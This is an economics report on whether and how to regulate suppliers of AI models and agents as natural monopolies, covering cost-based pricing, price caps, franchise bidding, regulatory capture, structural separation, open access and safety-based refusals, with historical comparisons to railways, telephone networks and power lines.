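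Profit taxes also raise little money when displaced workers first need it. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, the monopolist's profits could not cover those workers' losses until AI was about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. The main argument for tolerating monopoly profits is that they would speed up the development of AI, but Jackson and Kanik leave open whether they would.

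### Setting prices from costs

To cap the price at the competitive level, a regulator has to know what that level is. American utility commissions estimate it from the company's accounts, using rate-of-return regulation. Leaving taxes aside, Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation, gives the rule as

revenue allowed = operating cost + depreciation + permitted return × rate base

The rate base is the capital on which the company may earn a return, usually valued at its original cost less depreciation so far. The commission sets the price by dividing the allowed revenue by the sales it expects.

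Suppose the agent supplier has just spent $200 billion on data centres, has operating costs of $30 billion a year and sells 60 billion agent-hours a year. If the regulator expects the equipment to last five years, depreciation is $40 billion a year. A 10% return adds $20 billion, so the supplier may collect $90 billion, or $1.50 an hour. If the regulator instead expects it to last three years, depreciation rises to about $67 billion and the price to about $1.94.

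The companies that own such equipment disagree on how long it lasts. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. In the same month, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

Commissions and utilities argue at length about the permitted return, but in this example it affects the price much less than the assets' expected life does. Each percentage point of return is worth $2 billion a year, or about 3 cents an hour. Shortening the expected life from five years to three raises the price as much as increasing the return from 10% to 23% would.

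The price also changes over time, because the supplier earns a return only on the part of the $200 billion that customers haven't yet repaid. If it buys no new equipment and its sales stay the same, the prices are:

| Year | Price with a five-year life | Price with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $1.94 |
| 2 | $1.43 | $1.83 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $1.72 |
| 4 | $1.30 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $1.23 | $0.50 |

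If investors require exactly 10%, both schedules are worth the same to them, because each repays the $200 billion with interest. Underestimating the chips' life therefore mostly shifts the bill from later customers to earlier ones. Overestimating it is more dangerous. If the regulator assumes five years and the chips are worthless after three, customers have repaid $120 billion and $80 billion is still outstanding. Either customers keep paying for useless chips, or investors take the loss and demand a higher return before they fund the next data centre. If a rival with newer chips is allowed to sell, customers may leave before they have repaid any of the remaining $80 billion.

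The trained model is even harder to account for. In the example, training is part of the $30 billion of operating costs. A regulator could treat each model as capital instead, but would have to write it off within months because models go out of date so quickly.

Utility commissions usually set prices using a "test year", 12 months of costs and sales that they treat as typical until the next case, perhaps three to five years later. AI developers' revenue has grown so fast that a price based on the previous year would be badly out of date by the end of the hearing.

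The permitted return is also hard to set. The US Supreme Court has ruled that regulated companies are entitled to a return high enough to attract capital, so a commission can't just choose a low one. It can look up what a company pays its lenders, but it has to estimate what shareholders require. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied four decades of American electricity and gas cases. They find that over the past three decades, commissions allowed shareholders one to five percentage points more than standard estimates of what they required. Commissions also tended to round to whole numbers. Allowed returns rose quickly when the cost of capital rose and came down slowly when it fell, partly because utilities delayed new cases while the old terms suited them. Excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year on average, or between $3 billion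 and $11 billion depending on the assumptions.

### Spreading the cost of the data centres

At $1.50 an hour, customers still pay three times the running cost of 50 cents, so they pass up some work that would be worth doing. Netz describes a common remedy, the two-part tariff, in which customers pay a fixed fee for access and then the running cost for each unit. If the supplier had a million business customers, each would pay $60,000 a year for the data centres, plus 50 cents an hour. A bank could easily afford the fee, but an accountant working alone would probably give up agents. The fixed fee is the access fee from Athey and Scott Morton's model, and it keeps small firms out even when the supplier makes no excess profit.

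A regulator could also set different prices for different customers. Under a rule named after Frank Ramsey and Marcel Boiteux, the share of each price that goes toward fixed costs is

(price − running cost) ÷ price = k ÷ ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and the regulator sets k just high enough to cover the fixed costs. With k at 0.6, customers whose ε is 3 would pay about 63 cents an hour, and those whose ε is 1 would pay $1.25. This pricing prevents as little useful work as possible, but customers who have no alternative pay most of the bill. Netz cites a study of American railways in which the rule would have raised the price for captive coal shippers to "socially unacceptable levels". A hospital that had rebuilt its work around one supplier's agents would be in a similar position.

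### The incentive to overbuild

Rate-of-return regulation can also distort what the company buys. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed why, using a model that they applied to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Write R for revenue, W for the cost of labour and everything else except capital, K for capital, r for what the capital really costs and s for the permitted return. If the regulator holds the company exactly to its permitted return, then R − W = sK, and so

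profit = R − W − rK = (s − r)K

If the allowed rate of return, s, is higher than the cost of capital, r, the company's profit grows with every dollar of capital it owns. It therefore uses more capital, and less of everything else, than it would if it did the work in the cheapest way.

Suppose the agent supplier's capital costs 8% and the regulator permits a 10% return. The supplier could do the same work with $150 billion of data centres instead of $200 billion if it spent another $8 billion a year on engineers to write more efficient software. With five-year depreciation, its customers would pay $83 billion a year instead of $90 billion. But its excess profit, at 2% of the rate base, would fall from $4 billion to $3 billion. The supplier is therefore better off with the larger data centres, which earn its owners an extra $1 billion a year and cost its customers an extra $7 billion.

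Averch and Johnson found that this incentive might also lead a regulated company to expand into another regulated market, even at a loss, and drive out cheaper competitors. Suppose the agent supplier opens an accounting firm that loses $500 million a year but adds $40 billion of data centres to the rate base. The extra capital earns it $800 million a year, so it keeps the firm open and takes clients from accountants who could have done the work more cheaply. A regulator could prevent this by excluding that capital from the rate base, but it would have to work out which chips the accounting firm used.

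Economists have tested for overbuilding mainly in electricity. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared American power plants and reported that the effect was "strongly confirmed". Other studies of American data found no sign of it. In Japan, one study found significant overinvestment at seven of nine utilities, while another found much weaker support for the effect in the same industry. Netz thinks the evidence leans somewhat in favour of the effect, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis report that economists have regarded that evidence as quite weak.

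Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's own result is more recent and covers more companies. When a utility's permitted return on shareholders' money rose by one percentage point relative to what that money cost, it owned 3% to 4% more capital (2% to 4% in another version of the paper). They mostly compared each utility with itself over time. They looked for a source of variation that would better separate cause from coincidence but found none they trusted. They also found that most of the $7 billion comes from paying too high a return on capital that utilities would have owned anyway, and little of it from overbuilding.

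Overbuilding could add relatively more to customers' bills with chips than with power lines, which last for decades and are repaid slowly. An extra percentage point of return on $200 billion costs customers $2 billion a year directly. If the supplier also responded as utilities did, it would own another $6 billion to $8 billion of equipment. For chips that last five years, customers would pay about 30% of the price in the first year, or roughly another $2 billion. Some of the extra chips would do useful work, so not all of that would be waste.

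The larger risk is probably to efficiency, because better software and model design have driven the fall in token prices. If a software improvement halves the chips needed for each task, it halves the capital on which a regulated supplier can earn its return, unless customers buy enough extra work to use the idle chips.

Regulators have ways to limit overbuilding. A company keeps whatever it saves between rate cases, so slow hearings give it some reason to cut costs. Commissions can also review investments and refuse to let the company recover imprudent ones from customers. They did this with nuclear power plants, and Netz notes that several utilities went bankrupt as a result. To judge a $50 billion data centre the same way, a commission would need to know how much demand and how much improvement in software the supplier should have expected when it ordered the chips.

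### Price caps

When the British government privatized British Telecom (BT) in 1984, it instead limited yearly increases in the average price of a group of BT's services to inflation minus 3 percentage points. If inflation was 5%, the average price could rise by 2%. If BT cut its costs by more than the cap required, it kept the difference until the next review, so buying unnecessary equipment only reduced its profit. The regulator later tightened the cap in stages, to inflation minus 7.5 points by 1993.

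Netz explains that caps suit industries whose technology changes quickly, because the regulator doesn't have to reopen the company's accounts after every improvement. The regulator still has to guess how fast costs will fall. On Du's figures, the prices of cheap models have been falling by roughly 47% a year, far more than BT's 3 points. Suppose a regulator sets a cap of $1.50 an hour, equal to cost, and lowers it by 30% a year. After three years the cap is 51 cents. If costs have fallen by 50% a year, an hour costs 19 cents and the supplier can charge nearly three times its cost. If they have fallen by only 10% a year, an hour costs $1.09 and the supplier loses 58 cents on each one.

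The level of the cap also affects how hard the company tries to cut costs. In a model that Netz describes, a somewhat lower cap strengthens the incentive, because the company sells more units and gains from a lower cost on each of them. If the cap is so low that no affordable saving would make the company profitable, it stops trying and asks the regulator for a new hearing. A regulator that sets the cap too high therefore gives the supplier a large profit, and one that sets it too low ends up back at rate-of-return regulation.

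A company under a cap can also save money by making its product worse. Complaints about BT's service led its regulator to monitor quality as well as price. Telephone customers can tell when a call doesn't connect, but customers using AI agents may not notice that the supplier has moved their agents to a smaller model or cut the computing time each one spends on a problem. Under a cap on the price per token, the supplier would earn more by having its agents write more than necessary. Capping the price of a finished task would be better, but the supplier could then turn away difficult tasks.

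If a supplier charges an access fee as well as a usage fee, the regulator may cap the average revenue per hour, calculated from the previous year's hours. Netz reports David Sappington and David Sibley's finding that a supplier can get around such a cap by charging less one year to collect more in access fees the next. With a cap of $1.50, a usage fee of 50 cents and 60 billion hours last year, the supplier can collect $60 billion in access fees. If it had charged less last year and sold 80 billion hours, it could now collect $80 billion. Sappington and Sibley suggest fixing the hours at their level in the first year, or letting customers stay on the tariff they had before the cap. Customers of AI agents would also want new models, so the second remedy would work only if the old tariff covered them.

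### Bidding for the market

Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that governments could avoid most of this by auctioning the right to be the only supplier. A market with room for only one producer may still attract many bidders. The government can give the contract to whoever offers to charge the lowest price. In the agent example, if five developers could each do the work at $1.50 an hour, nobody could win with a bid much above that. The government wouldn't need to know how long chips last, because the bidders would risk their own money on their guesses.

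The economist Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 with the history of cable television in Oakland, California. The city awarded its franchise to a company that had offered basic service for $1.70 a month. Building the network took longer and cost more than the company had promised, and it asked for easier terms. Taking the franchise away would have meant a legal fight, a delay for subscribers and a dispute over what the half-built network was worth, so the city renegotiated. A bidder who expects this can promise a very low price and recover the money later.

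Williamson thought bidding would work badly wherever the winner has to make long-lasting investments and nobody can write down in advance everything that might happen. The second condition certainly applies to agents. A buyer who signed a long contract in 2023 for agents as good as GPT-4 would have been left with an obsolete product well before the contract ended. If the contract instead promised "the best available" agent, the two sides would argue about which agent that was.

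The first condition applies less than it did in Oakland. Cables last for decades, so a new franchise holder has to buy them from the old one. Chips may last only three to five years, so a franchise could end at about the time its equipment needs replacing, and challengers would have nearly the same costs as the incumbent. A contract could also require the loser to hand over a copy of its trained model, which costs almost nothing to make. But customers would still have built their routines around the incumbent's agents, and its staff would know how to run them.

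### Whether regulation lowers prices

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without electricity commissions between 1912 and 1937. Once they allowed for fuel costs, hydroelectric power, incomes and the size of the urban population, commissions had no significant effect on what customers paid. But city governments often controlled rates in states without a commission, so the comparison may show only that state commissions did no better than cities.

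Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. In one of his examples, the board that regulated American airlines had not admitted a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The companies in an industry gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to fight it. If an agent supplier persuaded its regulator to allow a price increase of 10 cents an hour, it would gain $6 billion a year on 60 billion hours. A million business customers would lose an average of $6,000 each, which is less than the legal fees for opposing the increase.

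McNish thinks that people exaggerate capture. He doubts that electricity companies have more political influence than carmakers or large technology companies, which have no utility commission to capture. He also points out that American regulators opened several industries to competition from the 1970s against the wishes of the companies they regulated, which fully captured regulators wouldn't have done. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that commissions tended to approve lower returns in fully litigated cases, which is weaker evidence for the same view. More staff and expertise could reduce the number of cases that companies win by default, which is a different problem from capture.

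Agent suppliers might be unusually hard to oversee, though. A commission checking a supplier's claims about computing costs would need engineers who understood the supplier's models, and most people with that knowledge work for AI developers or could earn more there.

### When to regulate

McNish has proposed five conditions for deciding when these costs are worth bearing. He argues that a government should regulate an asset or service as a natural monopoly only if it meets all five. He applies them to Google's index of the web and Facebook's database of users' posts, but not to AI models. The table applies them to the supply of general-purpose models in late 2026.

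| McNish's condition | Supply of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Average cost keeps falling with scale, or network effects persist because customers can't easily combine rival services | Partly met: one firm avoids duplicating development, but the saving may be small and many customers use several models |
| Competing versions differ little | Doubtful: models have different strengths, though many are close substitutes |
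| The asset can be separated from the owner's other businesses | Probably met: developers already rent their models to outside firms |
| It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough | Not met: the lead changed hands throughout autumn 2026 |
| Regulation would serve a compelling social purpose | Could be met if one company decided who could use agents |

A market can therefore meet the cost definition of a natural monopoly and still fail this test. The second condition excludes products such as video games, because people don't all want the same game, however cheap it would be. The fourth condition comes from experience with companies that looked unbeatable for a few years. McNish mentions Microsoft's operating system, and notes that AI changed the market for internet search while his article was in press.

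He means the last condition to be demanding, and thinks economic efficiency alone will almost never meet it. If one company made every soft drink and regulation would only make them slightly cheaper, he would not regulate it. A company that could refuse agents to a newspaper or a political party would be a stronger case for regulation, and closer to his worries about Google and Facebook.

An accounting firm that outgrew its rivals by organizing rented agents better would fail the first condition of McNish's test, because its costs rise in proportion to its work. Under that test, public utility regulation would be the wrong response however large the firm became. If the firm owned the only good agent, the test would apply to the agent, not the accounting firm.

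The test's weakness is that McNish doesn't say how many years are long enough. Railways and telephone networks changed slowly, so a government lost little by watching them for a decade. A developer whose agents were speeding up its own research might gain a lasting advantage in much less time.

### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They think the improvements that come from having several developers are certainly worth more than the money wasted on duplicate training runs. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's research, which won a Nobel prize in 2025 and found that companies innovate most when competition is strong enough to push them but not so strong that it wipes out the profit from a new idea. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be near that level of competition, with about four companies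 at the frontier and followers a few months behind.

Goldstein and Salib object most to the utility model, in which a government accepts one supplier and controls its prices and quality. The government would have to choose which improvements the supplier should make, or accept bids from companies that promised particular ones. Goldstein and Salib doubt that officials would choose well, but their main point is that even leading researchers disagree about what will work, so many companies have to make expensive bets, most of which will fail. A commission reviewing each investment for prudence would have to reject many of these bets, including some that would have succeeded.

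They also reject a proposal to pay AI companies' profits to users instead of shareholders, since the companies currently spend more on research than they earn. They doubt that government funding for new developers would add much to the private money already available. They prefer ordinary taxes and regulation to address harms such as job losses.

McNish partly answers the concern about innovation. America has regulated electricity for more than a century, and other companies have still invented many things that run on it. He would therefore regulate only basic services that have little left to improve, so that little innovation is lost. A web index may fit that description, but a frontier model doesn't, because customers want the model itself to improve. His argument would fit agents better if they stopped improving at some kinds of work, for example once they sorted invoices correctly every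 time.

Narechania argues instead that governments should act early. Customers may already be paying too much, and a company that has taken over its market will have more money and influence to resist regulation. This argument is stronger for agents than it was for earlier software, because a supplier of agents to most of the economy could threaten, or merely predict, widespread disruption if a regulator cut its prices.

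The evidence on competition favours holding off on price controls, as long as followers can match the leader within about half a year and customers can switch to them. Controls imposed now would rest on guesses about chip lives, demand and software that could be wrong by a factor of two within a year. But waiting has a drawback that Goldstein and Salib don't discuss. A commission that started work only after one supplier had won would have no independent record of what its agents cost to build and run, and would have to rely on the supplier's figures. Governments could require developers to report their chip lives and the cost data needed to test for natural monopoly, without controlling prices. From those reports, governments could also tell sooner whether followers were dropping out because they couldn't cover their costs.

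## Separating businesses and requiring open access

A price cap limits what a supplier of agents charges, but it doesn't stop the supplier from treating some customers worse than others. The supplier has a reason to do that if it also competes with them. Suppose a developer rents accounting agents to thousands of firms and runs an accounting firm of its own. After its costs, it earns $200 a year in agent fees for each client that the other firms serve, and $600 for each client it serves itself. If it slows the other firms' agents and 1,000 of their clients leave, it loses $200,000 in fees but gains $600 for every client who comes to it instead, so the slowdown is profitable if more than a third of those clients do.

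It stops being profitable if the other firms can easily rent from another supplier. If firms with another 5,000 clients switch suppliers in response, the developer loses a further $1 million. Even winning all 1,000 of the unhappy clients wouldn't make up for that loss.

Lawmakers have used two main remedies for vertical foreclosure of this kind. Structural separation bars the supplier from its customers' line of business. Common carriage lets the supplier compete with its customers but requires it to serve everyone, including its rivals, on reasonable and equal terms.

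### Worse service at the same price

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to its AI and also sells a product built on it. The supplier first sets a fee for outside firms and decides the quality of service each one gets, such as speed, usage limits, how much text the model can take in at once and which features it offers. The outside firms see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter choose how much effort to put into the rest of their product and what to charge, and then customers pick a product.

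In this model, the supplier gives its rivals worse service than its own product when

α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, α is the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own product, s₀ is its market share and s is each rival's share. Together they measure what the supplier gains by drawing customers to its own product. On the right, p is the fee, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals get. These measure the fees the supplier loses when rivals stay away.

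Suppose α is 0.8, m is 0.5, and the supplier has half of the market while each rival has 5%. Suppose also that ρ is 0.5 and η is 0.2. Holding market shares fixed, and with Besanson's baseline for the cost of providing quality, the model gives these results:

| Fee each rival pays (p) | Quality of rivals' service, as a share of the supplier's own |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.025 | 45% |

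When rivals pay less for agents, the supplier earns less from them and so has less to lose by driving them away. A regulator who only capped the price of agents could therefore leave the supplier's rivals with cheaper but much worse agents. Worse agents also reduce what a rival gets out of its own effort, so the rival puts in less.

The model probably overstates this incentive. In it, each rival pays a flat fee, so the supplier loses nothing when a rival shrinks but stays in business. Real developers mostly charge by use, so they lose revenue when a rival does fewer tasks. The model also has only one supplier, and Besanson accepts that software that switches between several developers' AI models weakens the incentive.

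Besanson also estimates the quality gap for real companies, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. These figures don't follow from the model. The quality that a supplier gives itself is α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀), and s₀ × (1 − s₀) is never more than a quarter. With Besanson's values for Google, 0.8 and 0.4, that is at most 0.08, so the gap can't be 0.27. Besanson calls the estimates illustrative, along with a figure of $35 billion to $95 billion a year for the harm to users, which assumes a loss of $8 to $25 per person. The model is more useful for the directions of the effects than for their sizes.

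Two extensions matter for agents. In the first, the supplier treats everyone equally until rivals have built their products around its service, then lets the service get worse. If a rival could earn $1 million a year with another supplier but switching would cost $300,000, the supplier can worsen the service until the rival earns only $700,000. In the second, the supplier keeps its best model for itself and a few partners. Competition tends to wear away an advantage in speed, but this advantage lasts until the supplier releases the model or another developer matches it.

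### Rules for the supplier's customers

Separation would leave a supplier that has no product of its own to favour, but it could still charge its customers a lot. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study roughly that situation. One provider sets a price for fine-tuning its model and another for running it. Two firms, which could be makers of legal assistants, decide how much of their own data to use for fine-tuning and then set their prices. More data makes a better product, but the cost of preparing it rises with the square of the amount, and so does the provider's computing bill. Qian and colleagues compare three policies:

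| Policy | When consumers gain | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger price competition between the two firms | When computing or data preparation is expensive | Provider and firms can both gain |
| Subsidies for computing | When both are cheap | Provider and firms can both gain |
| Stronger competition on quality | Always | Provider gains, firms lose |

Price competition can lead firms to spend less on improving their products, because thinner margins mean they earn less from each customer a better product attracts. In a simple case of the model, with no fees and a data cost of 1, raising the price competition parameter from 0 (none) to 1 (moderate) cuts the data each firm uses by about 35%. As computing gets cheaper, policies that promote price competition may stop working, and subsidies may begin to work.

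Competition on quality is therefore the safest kind to encourage, and a regulator can do so without setting prices, for instance by publishing how often each firm's legal assistant makes things up. But the provider keeps part of the gain, so this policy does little to limit a provider's power.

### Developers and their customers since 2025

Programming tools are the clearest example of a developer competing with its customers. Cursor, Windsurf, Replit and GitHub Copilot used Anthropic's Claude models when Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of $2.5 billion and had 54% of the market for AI programming tools, according to industry reports that Besanson collected. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gave its own tool better service.

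Outsiders would have had trouble finding such evidence. In spring 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that the complaints are equally consistent with a supplier taking advantage of customers who had become dependent on it and with an ordinary shortage of chips.

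Open refusals of access are easier to document than secret degradation. In June 2025, Anthropic cut back Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The OpenAI deal fell through, another startup bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's access was restored within weeks. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by ChatGPT, treats this as the clearest case and finds no proof that providers secretly degrade the work of organizations that criticize them. In August 2025, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Claude to help build a competing product.

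Similarly, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought it in August 2026 for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, OpenAI proposed to end supply on November 12 and said it would not provide future models, including its forthcoming Astra. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

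The distrust may be genuine, but OpenAI also had reasons to hurt a competitor. Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) describes the decision as an escalation of a long feud, which had already led to a trial over Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI. The damage was probably small. Hart's *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's AI traffic at only 5%, and Cursor already had a model built with SpaceX. The same cutoff would have seriously harmed a firm that got 95% of its agents from one supplier.

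Microsoft, by contrast, opened up its AI assistant, Copilot, which had relied on OpenAI's models. By March 2026, customers could use Claude for much of the same work. Copilot's share of paying AI users had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% in six months, so Microsoft may have done this because it was losing customers.

### Railways

American railways often gave large shippers secret discounts, which ruined smaller shippers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and stop favouring particular customers. It also generally banned them from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. The commission that enforced the Act was weak, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not set rates. Secret discounts continued. Congress strengthened the ban on them in 1903, and in 1906 it let the commission set maximum rates.

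The 1906 law, the Hepburn Act, also stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Several railways in Pennsylvania owned coal mines and also carried coal for independent mines. A high freight rate hurt the independents, while a railway's own mines paid that rate to their owner. Narechania and Sitaraman use this law as their example of structural separation, and say it covered goods from any company in which a railway had a stake. Congress's wording was about that broad, but in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a coal company didn't count. Railways could therefore keep their mines by putting them in a separate company, and the government needed years of further lawsuits to break up the largest combinations.

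A law that barred AI developers from their customers' businesses would also have to say how large a stake counts as ownership, because big technology companies often hold large stakes in developers without owning them outright.

### The Bell System

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T to split off its equipment maker. The 1956 settlement left AT&T's Bell System whole, but confined it to regulated telephone service and made it license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found in 2020 that, after the settlement, later patents cited Bell's nearly 8,000 patents about 17% more often than comparable ones. Young, small companies accounted for much of the increase, but it came only from outside telecommunications. Bell still bought its equipment from itself, so an inventor with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell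 it to. Open technology is of limited use to new companies if the old monopolist still controls access to customers.

The break-up of 1984 tackled that second problem. AT&T kept the long-distance business, the equipment maker and the laboratories, and gave up the local networks to seven regional companies. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier equally well, and couldn't offer long-distance service or make equipment. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. Long-distance prices fell too, although much of the drop came from regulators cutting the fees that carriers paid to the local networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that telecommunications patents by American inventors rose 19% after the break-up, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase.

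These two studies are the best evidence that such remedies help innovation. But each covers a single event, and the break-up in the second overlapped with the arrival of cheap computers, so their effects are hard to separate.

In 1996 Congress required open access to local telephone networks. Their owners had to lease parts of them to competitors at regulated prices based on what an efficient network would cost, and could enter the long-distance business once they had opened up. By 2005, competitors served almost a fifth of American telephone lines, mostly over leased equipment. But the owners fought the rules in court for eight years, and a 2004 ruling led the regulator to drop the most important leasing requirement. AT&T and MCI, the largest firms that had relied on it, stopped seeking household customers, and two of the network owners bought them.

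### Power lines, broadband and train tracks

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also chose open access in 1996. Its Order 888 let utilities keep their power plants and transmission lines, but made them publish terms for using the lines and buy transmission for their own wholesale sales on the same terms. Each utility still calculated how much spare capacity its lines had, so it could claim to a competitor that a line was full. Partly for that reason, the commission tightened the rules in 2007. By then many utilities had handed control of their lines to independent operators that also ran regional power markets. Steve Cicala found in a 2022 study that these markets cut the cost of generating electricity by about 5%, mainly because cheaper plants ran more.

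In Britain, BT owned the local telephone lines that its broadband competitors needed. To avoid a full competition inquiry, it agreed in 2005 to put the lines in a division called Openreach, which had to sell to BT's own retail business and to competitors on the same terms, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. The number of lines that competitors ran with their own equipment rose from a few hundred thousand to more than five million by the end of 2008. BT could still influence where Openreach invested, and in 2017 the regulator pushed it to make Openreach a legally separate company. That year the regulator also fined BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid the compensation it owed other providers for late deliveries in 2013 and 2014. The fine came more than two years after the underpayments, even though they were visible in the accounts and the regulator had years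 of experience overseeing a separate division.

Separation can also raise costs. Many European countries have separated the ownership or management of railway tracks from that of trains. In 2013, Fumitoshi Mizutani and Shuji Uranishi compared separated and integrated railways in Europe and East Asia, and found that separation lowered costs on lightly used networks and raised them on busy ones. Trains and tracks presumably need closer coordination when there is little room for delay. AI developers also run their chips close to capacity, and design models and data centres to suit each other, so separating the two may raise their costs too.

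### Where to draw the line for agents

The remedies need a bottleneck, and for agents it could be any of four things:

| Bottleneck | What separation would forbid | What equal access would require |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A chip designer running its own AI models | Serving all developers equally while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | A cloud company selling models or agents | One public price list for computing power |
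| Model | A developer selling products built on its model | The same model and features for outside firms |
| Agent | A developer running an accounting firm | The same agent for other accounting firms |

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to separate cloud computing from the businesses built on top of it. They would treat computing power as a standard product, like electricity, that anyone can buy for any use. If it is efficient for one company to both design chips and run the cloud, they would allow that but keep the company out of the model business. They consider separation easier to enforce than a rule that a company treat its customers equally, because regulators only have to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, regulators have to investigate prices and service, and customers may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

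That advantage shrinks towards the bottom of the table. Carrying coal and mining it are different activities, so a court could tell which one a railway was doing. But an agent that prepares and files a tax return by itself does most of what an accounting firm does. A law that barred the developer from accounting might also force it to stop renting out the agent. If the law allowed renting, the developer could sell finished tax returns to the public for a dollar each and claim to be renting out the agent.

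Combining the developer and the user of a model also has benefits. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an integrated firm that pays itself no licence fee, so it earns more from adapting the AI to its work and does more of it. But the firm gives up the chance to switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt. That loss should matter more when the best model changes often, as it did in autumn 2026. Separation would therefore do the least harm when competition between developers is strong, which is also when it would be least necessary.

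Besanson treats separation as a last resort for similar reasons. The proposal would apply equal-access duties to a supplier only when customers depend on its service and would find it hard to switch, it competes with those customers in several markets, and there is evidence of discrimination.

### Sharing scarce capacity

Equal terms are simple to apply when there are enough agents for everyone. Suppose a developer can run 1 million agents, its own accounting firm wants 400,000 of them and outside firms want 1.2 million. If the developer serves its own firm first, outsiders get half of what they want. If everyone gets the same share of their request, 62.5%, the developer's firm gets 250,000 and outsiders get 750,000. But the developer's firm can then request 800,000, which lowers everyone's share to 50% and gives the firm the 400,000 it wanted.

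If capacity is auctioned, the developer's firm can bid up the price that outsiders pay, and the extra money goes to the firm's owner. A regulator could instead divide capacity according to past use, but that would shut out new firms. Experience with power lines suggests that an independent body should measure and divide the capacity. That body would need to see the developer's data centres in detail.

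### Detecting worse service

Besanson proposes that auditors send identical tasks through the developer's own product and the service it sells to outsiders, at the same time of day, and repeat this for months. Repetition would help distinguish a temporary shortage from a lasting difference.

The number of tasks they would need depends on the size of the difference. If agents finish 60% of tasks through one route and 57% through the other, an audit would need about 4,200 tasks on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5.50 a task, the cost of a single agent in the GPT-6.1 Sol programming test, the audit would cost about $46,000. Small differences in accuracy per step are easier to detect on long tasks. In the earlier 100-step example, where losing one percentage point of accuracy per step cut the success rate from 37% to 13%, about 50 tasks on each route would be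 enough.

The statistics are easier than designing a fair test. A developer might recognize the auditors' tasks and give them better treatment, so some tests should run through ordinary customers' accounts. The developer's own product also comes with instructions, stored documents and tools that improve its results, and officials would have to decide which of these rivals are entitled to. Besanson would tolerate some difference in quality, partly because no measurement is exact and partly because a developer that could never gain from its own product would invest less. The suggested allowance is 0.10 to 0.15 on the model's quality scale, but it isn't derived from the model.

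Openreach's rules are a better starting point. If the developer's own accounting firm had to order agents through the same interface as everyone else, regulators would have only one service to inspect. The developer could still tune that service to suit its own firm, but it couldn't secretly give the firm a faster one.

### Refusing on safety grounds

Common carriers have always been able to refuse some customers, and AI developers have an unusually good reason to do so, since some customers could do serious damage with a powerful agent. But a developer could give the same reason when it only wants to hurt a rival. Besanson would accept a restriction as genuine if the developer publishes its reasons in advance, gives access to everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and states the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely.

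In Besanson's view, Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 met these conditions. Because Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability, it gave the model to about 12 partners to secure their software, leaving out roughly 95% of paying customers. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

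OpenAI's treatment of Cursor is harder to judge by this standard. OpenAI published its reasons and mentioned its responsibility for how customers use Astra. But the reasons concerned the conduct of one owner's companies, and OpenAI offered no conditions that SpaceX could meet to get the models back. A fair test would be whether OpenAI has dropped other customers that broke its terms in similar ways but didn't compete with it. If the breach was training a rival model on OpenAI's answers, that might justify refusing access on commercial grounds, but it isn't a safety reason.

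Railway regulation settled a similar conflict differently. American railways would rather not carry chlorine, which is deadly if a tank car leaks in a city, but in 2009 their regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote prices for chlorine shipments. The government sets the safety rules for dangerous cargo, and a railway that follows them can't refuse to carry it. For agents, the government could similarly write a public standard for risky customers and uses, which developers would apply to everyone. Developers would then have much less room to refuse customers on a pretext, provided the government could keep the standard up to date as the models changed.

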